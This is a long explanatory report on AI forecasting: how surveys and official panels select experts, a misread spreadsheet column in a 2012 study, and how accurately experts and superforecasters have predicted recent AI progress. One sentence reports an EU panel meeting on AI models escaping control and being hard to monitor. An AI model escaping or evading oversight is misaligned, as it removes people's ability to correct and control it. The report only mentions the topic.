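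LEAP gives each of the four groups a quarter of the weight in its results. Before other adjustments, one economist therefore counts as much as 119 / 68 = 1.75 policy researchers. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. The share of employees of top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. The organisers reweighted the answers to match the invitations, which barely changed the results. But reweighting cannot show whether the laboratory employees who declined think differently from those who accepted.

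Panellists could also recommend other people, and the organisers asked each panellist to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. A recommended person had to fit one of the panel's other categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations, with a lower threshold of 300 for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The citations did not have to be for work on AI, so a much-cited philosopher could qualify. Fewer than ten of the people who joined by recommendation were outside all four groups.

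The only LEAP forecasters chosen for their accuracy are 60 superforecasters, and Murphy and colleagues list them separately from the experts. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, although the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. That comes to roughly $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters, before any prizes for accuracy.

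A 2026 survey on AI's economic effects, which recruited from many of the same places, had stricter rules for economists. They needed a doctorate in economics or a related field and a job as an economist with an organisation in a member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They also needed either a post at one of the 100 top-ranked institutions or a minimum number of citations (300 for specialists in AI or growth, 1,000 for well-known economists in general). An economist whose only post is at Peking University would be ineligible because China is not an OECD member. Specialists in AI also had to have published on the economics of AI, and papers that dealt only with ethics or law did not count. The organisers used an AI agent with web search to check who met the rules. The first version was unreliable, so they repeated the check with a better one after collecting the answers.

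Rules that define experts by their experience can also select for certain opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Its 272 participants qualified by having worked on AI risk for at least two years or by having produced at least three substantial works, though only three people qualified on publications alone. Nine participants worked for a frontier AI company. The rule probably favours people who are worried about AI, because they are more likely to choose to work on its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect similar self-selection among AI researchers and forecasters. This bias is acceptable in a study that ranks risks against one another, but the same rule would be a poor way to choose experts to judge whether AI is dangerous at all.

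*Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey on whether computers might one day have experiences of their own, was more open to philosophers. Its participants included David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, and Patrick Butlin. Both had also commented on the questionnaire while the organisers were developing it. The field is so small that the people best able to improve a survey are often also the ones who answer it.

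### Official panels

Governments want advice that other governments and the public will accept, so they also consider where experts come from and who employs them. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She could not have taken part in the AI Impacts survey, but she has spent years reporting on how governments and online platforms spread falsehoods. That knowledge is useful for judging AI's effects on society, though not for predicting when a capability will arrive.

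Most of the other members are professors of computer science or a related subject. The UN's *Panel Members* also lists the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a physicist who studies radiation in space, a specialist in children's rights online and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce each have an employee on the panel. No country has more than two members. None of the members' biographies mentions forecasting experience.

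The European Union would have turned those company employees away. It has a 60-member scientific panel to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI, and the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) set out who could apply. Candidates needed:

- a doctorate in a relevant area, or equivalent experience
- a proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects
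- expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as risk assessment, cybersecurity or the evaluation of AI models
- independence from every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models

The Commission gives forecasting AI capabilities and risks as an example of expertise in evaluation. A superforecaster who specialised in AI could therefore apply, but would still have to show scientific impact.

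Under the independence rule, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one from the day they apply until the end of their two-year term. Applicants also had to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, along with their investments and any relevant interests of close family. People who worked for a provider before applying can still be members, and the panel includes Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024.

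Excluding current employees avoids a conflict of interest but also leaves out the people who know most about unreleased systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides a partial remedy in the EU. With the support of a third of the panel, a member who is leading a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the Commission can refuse. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) explains that companies can give their views separately, through an Advisory Forum that includes industry and start-ups.

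Nationality also counts. Each EU country should have one to three members, provided that a qualified person applies and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. Before the selection, Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* criticised this rule and questioned whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the job. It argued for choosing people with a record of following the most advanced AI, exercising foresight and scrutinising companies' claims. Malta and Cyprus each have one member on the final list. A quota may reduce the panel's expertise, but a panel drawn from three or four countries would find it harder to persuade the other governments to act on its warnings.

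The EU panel's work already goes beyond present-day systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the members held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. Self-improving AI is partly a forecasting question, and the Commission selected few of the members for their forecasting expertise.

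Bengio also sits on the EU panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. He is an obvious choice for all three roles, but if the three bodies issue the same warning, a reader should not treat it as three independent judgments, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another.

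Founders and philosophers have a way into most of these groups, while a novelist would nearly always need a second career.

| Survey or panel | Founder of an AI company | Philosopher | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Only with a recent paper at a listed venue | Only with a recent paper at a listed venue | Only with a recent paper at a listed venue |
| LEAP | Yes, as an industry expert | Through a think tank or a recommendation | No obvious route |
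| 2026 economic survey | Yes, if the company has a significant US presence | Through a US think tank | No obvious route |
| 2026 Delphi study | Only after work on AI risk | Yes, after work on AI risk | Only after work on AI risk |
| UN panel | Yes, several members have founded companies | Yes, one is a member | None is a member |
| EU panel | Not while tied to an AI provider | Yes, with relevant research | Only with relevant research |

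### Famous outsiders

People can also become authorities on AI without being selected. Galanos (2019), a sociologist of technology, studied how this happened between 2014 and 2018 in *Exploring expanding expertise*. Galanos compiled a chronology of policy documents from the EU, the UK and the US and public warnings that AI threatened human existence. Many of the warnings came from "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who had begun to speak about another. Galanos argues that their statements in the press influenced the policy documents and that experts in AI itself were largely absent from the debate.

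The best-known warnings of those years fit this description. In October 2014 Elon Musk, then known for his car and rocket companies, said AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says both men popularised such scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

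Their influence on governments is harder to establish. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics which noted that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The order of events is consistent with Galanos's account, but officials could have taken the idea from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* or from AI researchers. A White House report of October 2016 also discussed the fear of superintelligent machines, but concluded that it should have little effect on current policy.

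In May 2014 the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published a warning about AI by four scientists, including Hawking and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The headline named only Hawking, which supports Galanos's complaint about the press. But Russell's involvement weakens the claim that the warnings came from people who knew nothing about the subject.

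Two years later, AI researchers argued in public about what their colleagues believed. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. He had asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also criticised the earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

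Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates and drawn a conclusion about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, yet he was among the most prominent people warning about AI. They added that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put the chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome from human-level AI at 15% or more. Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's conclusion did not follow from his question. Etzioni had a fair point about Müller and Bostrom's sample, but he had not asked his own chosen experts about the risk.

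Later surveys did ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 58% of researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. A majority also thought Russell's central worry, that an advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, was at least a very important problem. Yet 55% said people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to take the danger seriously while thinking the public misunderstands it.

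Other specialists sounded calmer. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also cite a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. The three surveys asked different questions, and a person can be optimistic overall and still see a 5% chance of disaster. Even so, journalists can find a survey to support either a worried or an optimistic account of what experts think.

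In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell; the company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei; the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett; Bill Gates; and the musician Grimes. The website let readers separate the AI scientists from the "other notable figures".

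After that statement, nobody could reasonably say that only outsiders feared extinction. But it could not replace a survey, because a list of signatures does not show how many people saw the text and declined to sign. The wording was also broad enough that someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could sign it. And the statement did not refute Galanos's account of who had shaped the debate between 2014 and 2018, because outsiders can dominate a discussion even if many experts turn out to agree with them.

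An organiser looking for AI experts in 2023 would have invited rather different people from one looking in 2005. According to Galanos, researchers who worked on neural networks once avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared it would create unrealistic expectations. Researchers who wrote explicit rules for machines to follow dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics. After neural networks succeeded, the people who built them became the AI experts, and Hinton became a leading commentator on the risks.

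### Executives and the press

The press gives people standing on AI by quoting and ranking them. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) explained that *Time*'s first list included leaders, policymakers, artists and entrepreneurs. One was the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Time (2023) praised as one of AI's sharpest critics. The list measured influence, which does not require skill at prediction. Even so, LEAP invited all 173 people on the 2023 and 2024 lists, then excluded anyone who did not fit one of its four groups. A founder could join as an industry expert, but Chiang's fiction would not have qualified him. Twelve people from the lists took part.

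Journalists who want a confident forecast may find it easiest to get one from people at some distance from the research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a similar pattern while studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. The engineers who measured the missiles' accuracy knew how uncertain their measurements were. Opponents of the missile programme also had doubts. The most certain people were between these two groups. They were committed to the programme and relied on the measurements but did not make them. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the "certainty trough".

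In AI, the trough might contain executives, investors and sales staff who depend on the technology but do not train models. Founders who still do research would be outside it. However, the pattern does not always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that people who build models can also become too attached to them to see their faults. Nobody seems to have tested the idea properly on AI forecasts. LEAP would be a good place to start because it collects ranges as well as single figures, so researchers could compare how wide each group's ranges are.

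The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks the press lets executives make overconfident predictions and face no consequences when they are wrong. He wrote *Promises are cheap* in February 2026, after Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made sweeping promises to the *Financial Times*. In it, he complained that newspapers repeat executives' predictions without mentioning what the speakers stand to gain or how their earlier predictions turned out. He also wanted reporters to seek independent opinions more often. He argued that editors like stories in which everything is about to change because they attract readers.

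Marcus supported his case with failed predictions, but anyone can pick some out of a long career. He cited Hinton's claim, made about a decade earlier, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Hinton was at Google then but was not an executive, so a rule that applied only to executives would not have covered his prediction. Marcus also has an interest in the debate, since he has built much of his public reputation on criticising AI companies. By his own standard, a newspaper that quotes him should mention this and say how accurate his past predictions have been.

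The press has good reasons to report what executives predict. Executives see new systems early and decide how many billions to spend on the next ones. When the head of a large company says that AI will soon do most office work, the statement is evidence of what the company plans to build and sell, even if the date is wrong. Publication also creates a dated record that others can later score, which makes it harder for executives to forget what they said.

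Marcus's complaint is compatible with all of this, because he was asking for context. A reporter could add a sentence on the speaker's financial stake and another on the last deadline the speaker set. Where LEAP has asked a similar question, the reporter could also print the panel's median beside the executive's date, which will often be much earlier.

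## Do AI researchers predict different dates from everyone else?

Who counts as an expert matters less if everyone predicts much the same dates. For several years, the best-known evidence that they do was a finding that came from a mistake in reading a spreadsheet. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that they could see no difference between the timeline forecasts of experts and those of journalists, writers and other amateurs, and writers on AI often cited this result.

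### The misread column

The data came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI and was then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature back to 1950 for the institute and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some idea of when a machine would match human thinking. Few came with a probability, so Armstrong turned each one into a single date. He took the midpoint of any range, but when someone said "within thirty years", he had to judge whether that was a range or a deadline.

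Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions they classified as expert with 33 they classified as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving showed a similar pattern. Experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. They concluded that no category of forecaster stood out, so there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on when AI will arrive.

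Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the public spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The closest column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with eight possible entries that included "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and other labels to 33, which matched the sizes of the two groups in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

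"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, whether the speaker's own or someone else's. A researcher who gave detailed reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on a researcher's word could count as an expert. For example, the non-experts included Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of general intelligence, and the experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them.

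These double entries made up just over a tenth of the data. Grace counted about ten obviously doubtful classifications among the 95, and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons. The two labels matched real expertise fairly well, but not well enough for the comparison to mean much.

Correcting the error removed the evidence that experts and amateurs give the same dates, but it did not prove that they give different ones. Some of the paper's other results did not depend on the column. Of the 95 predictions by experts and amateurs combined, 34 (36%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and people had been making such predictions for decades. A forecast of "about twenty years" therefore deserves some suspicion, whether it comes from an expert or an amateur.

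### Sorting people by what they do

AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by the kind of work they did. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. The editors removed duplicates, survey averages, entries not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. For each prediction, they recorded the earliest year by which the forecaster said or implied that human-level AI would more likely than not exist.

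Armstrong later calculated how many people in each group had predicted that AI was 10 to 25 years away, or more than 75 years away, and Grace published his figures with the correction.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
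| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Because 13% of six people is less than one person, the last two columns must come from a larger set of predictions than the first two. That set probably included forecasts from before 2000.

On these figures, the people who worked on AGI agreed with the futurists rather than with other AI researchers. The median predictions of the two groups of researchers were 18 years apart. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and sixty or more among the least optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. A survey that treated all AI researchers as a single group of experts would have hidden the largest disagreement between specialists.

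AI Impacts raised two possible explanations for the difference. AGI researchers may have known something that others did not, or the field may have attracted optimists, the kind of self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among AI researchers in general. Comparing dates cannot distinguish between the two.

The figures for futurists and others could easily change. In a group of six, the median is halfway between the third and fourth answers, so one more prediction could move it by decades. The predictions also span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier than the other groups did. The results describe what a few dozen people said in public well before the current generation of AI systems existed.

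### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

In predictions made before 2000, AI researchers gave the earliest dates. The median date was 1988 among seven AI researchers and 2031 among eight futurists. About 70% of the researchers named a date earlier than any futurist did. This was partly because the researchers made their predictions earlier, when nearly everyone in the field was optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median wait in the whole dataset. If each had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

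Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made two of the best-known mistaken forecasts. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules kept it out. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man could do within twenty years, but by 1985 they were nowhere near it.

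Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Three years later, Darrach's article in *Life* quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Darrach was probably counted among the "experts" of 2012 because the prediction in his article rested on Minsky's authority.

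Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists, which Marcus holds against him, came half a century later, when Hinton's methods were already succeeding. He made it at a conference in Toronto in 2016, where he also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He allowed that the forecast might take ten years to come true. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists and often could not find enough. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not about the direction.

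That defence has some merit, because software did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans. But the number of doctors a hospital needs to train also depends on regulation, legal liability, the demand for scans and the parts of the job that do not involve looking at images. Hinton gave a confident answer about training although his expertise covered only part of the question.

People remember these forecasts because they failed, so they don't show how often academics are wrong. But even Simon, Minsky and Hinton, who all won the Turing Award, named dates that were much too early. Kurzweil has also made many predictions with specific dates, some right and some wrong.

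### Volunteers and people who were asked

Simon, Minsky and Hinton each chose to make their predictions in public. Researchers who answer a questionnaire haven't chosen to publicize a prediction, and that seems to affect the dates they give. AI Impacts compared the medians of seven surveys with public statements by roughly similar people.

In four of the comparisons there was a single date on each side:

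- AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel gave a median of 2062, against 2051 in public statements.
- Participants at a 2009 conference on AGI gave 2040, against 2033.
- A survey by the sociologist William Bainbridge produced 2085, against 2062.
- AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel gave 2031, two years earlier than the statements.

In the other three comparisons, the survey median fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts gave a ballpark estimate of about a decade for the overall gap. Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements in the data, which makes two of the seven comparisons less clear.

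A gap of this kind can appear even if everyone is honest. Suppose nine researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040 and so on up to 2070, so their median date is 2050. If only the five with the earliest dates think the subject is urgent enough to write articles about, the median published date is 2040. Anyone who relies on the articles will think the group expects AGI ten years sooner than it does.

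The real gap may be wider than the one in the data. Someone who says publicly that machines will match people by 2100 may expect it by 2050 and have mentioned 2100 only because the discussion was about the end of the century, but the dataset records 2100. Survey organisers usually ask directly for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, so their figures have less of this problem.

Selection effects affect any comparison between academics and outsiders. Professors' views are usually known from surveys, and those of founders and futurists from what they chose to say in interviews, books and speeches. Part of the difference would therefore remain even if the two groups held identical views. 80,000 Hours recommends looking at a wide sample of AI researchers, not just those working on AGI, as one way to reduce this problem. Surveys still have some selection effects, as LEAP's uneven response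 rates showed.

Some critics have suspected forecasters of a more personal motive. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI within their own lifetime, and in the strict version near the end of it, just in time for the technology to save them from death. Under the strict version, a forecaster of 30 would tend to place AI about fifty years away, and a forecaster of 70 about ten.

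They do not. AI Impacts calculated a correlation of −0.017 in the dataset between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI, so age accounted for roughly 0.03% of the variation. Armstrong and Sotala had already tested the stricter claim that people predict AI will arrive around the time they die, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the speaker's date of death. Only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of that date, before or after. This test did not use the misread column, so the error does not affect it. Many people do expect to see AI in their lifetime, but someone who always says "twenty years" will usually fit that description without considering their own death.

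### Experts, superforecasters and the public in LEAP

LEAP avoids several weaknesses of the old dataset. It asks everyone the same questions at the same time, defines each outcome in advance and has dozens of people in each group. Its organisers can also see when the same person changes their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests this may help to separate real changes of opinion from noise.

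In the first three rounds, during 2025, the four kinds of expert gave similar answers. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, reports 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as computer scientists and economists, on questions about AI progress. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen may reflect small real differences, but they are hard to interpret because the same people answered many of the questions, so the comparisons are not independent. Most groups had about 70 people, so modest differences between them could easily have gone undetected.

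The result still counts against two popular beliefs, that economists are the sceptics about AI and that AI company employees are the enthusiasts. The heads of the leading companies gave much earlier dates than the panel did, but the industry employees on the panel did not differ noticeably from the other members. The response from the top laboratories was low, however, so the panel may have missed some of the most optimistic employees.

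Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between professions. When asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts said 50% or more, and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less.

Differences were clearer between the experts and everyone else. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions and more on 21%. Superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the questions, and where they differed, superforecasters usually predicted less progress. The median expert predicted that 20% of American ride-hailing trips would be in driverless cars by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters. On drug discovery, however, superforecasters expected AI to account for 45% of the drug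 sales in question in 2040, compared with 25% for the experts and 15% for the public.

### Dates for AGI in 2026

In April and May 2026 LEAP asked when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the article describes AGI as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, a higher standard of skill.

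Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but a slightly earlier date, 2047.

These experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Their median chance of that was 80%, so combining the two medians gives an overall chance of roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the unconditional date in the late 2050s.

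The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the two are not directly comparable. The researchers' question included physical work, and their date did not assume that the event would happen this century.

The groups disagreed more on a narrower, nearer-term question. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Asked when this figure would reach eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The first results from the panel's near-term forecasts have begun to arrive, and they allow a first check on whether any group's optimism is justified.

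On average, all three groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had in 2025. In both years the panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about half in nine months, while the gap between the public and experts grew slightly.

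About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The shift is in estimates of AI's impact, which someone can raise without predicting an earlier date for AGI.

### A dispute over scenarios

LEAP's first report misstated how fast the panel expected AI to progress. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

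A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist might see a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI by 2030, in which case everyone would vote for "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress at all, in which case nobody would. That panellist could reasonably answer 51%, the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, or 100%, the more likely outcome. The published figures don't show which way people reasoned.

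The institute changed its wording after the pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the argument. Since November 2025, *Introducing LEAP* has said that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The same reader also complained, without prompting a correction, that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. People who expected slower progress could still choose "slow" as the nearest match. But making this the slowest option may make faster progress seem like a moderate forecast, and we cannot tell from the answers how many people thought even the slow scenario was too fast.

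### Five groups and the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used a similar set of scenarios, which also mention dishwashers, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) finished it, and 121 of those met the entry rules. Most of the results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts", so readers can learn little from them about how staff at AI companies differ from people who study those companies from outside.

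The groups made similar forecasts about the pace of AI progress. The average economist gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, the average superforecaster 12.6% and the average member of the public 18.1%. Economists differed more from one another than the group averages did, with a quarter of them giving 6.7% or less and another quarter giving 20% or more. The contrast was larger for slow progress, where the three group averages ranged from 38.6% to 45% but the middle half of economists ranged from about 17% to 60%.

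All the groups also expected the American economy to grow at about its usual rate until 2030, with medians of 2.4% or 2.5% a year. Their forecasts differed when Karger and colleagues asked them to assume rapid progress had occurred and look ahead to the late 2040s.

| Group | Expected annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | Typical 80% range under rapid progress |
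|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

AI experts and economists disagreed substantially about what very capable AI would do to the economy, since an economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years and one growing at 5.3% doubles in a little over 13. But the typical member of each group gave a range that included the other group's median.

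Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of uncertainty in the economists' forecasts by combining all their forecasts of growth up to 2030 into one distribution and dividing its variance into parts. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, since people gave ranges and not just single figures. Another 16% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how much progress there would be. At least among economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey, these results count against economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

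The division is imperfect because each scenario bundled advances in research, software and robotics. Two economists who both assumed "rapid progress" may have imagined different machines, and that difference would appear in the results as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues judged this a minor problem based on the written explanations, because people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

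A more serious problem is that the groups may have agreed because of how the survey presented its questions. It displayed past economic data prominently beside them, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to that data. If an economist, an engineer and a member of the public all started from the same line on a chart, their forecasts would look alike even if their beliefs about AI differed.

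## Who has forecast recent AI progress most accurately?

Many short-term forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of AGI in 2050. Most are about benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and problems in mathematics. Nearly every group expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters, who have the best records on other subjects, were usually less accurate than AI experts.

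### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts to debate the questions again and submit new forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to encourage explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

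By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Three of the questions were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

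| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, these probabilities give an average Brier score of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The experts did better on all four questions, but both averages are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

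Forecasters had made the same kind of error in an earlier contest. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests. They had considered scores as high as the actual results very unlikely.

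Across all 38 XPT questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

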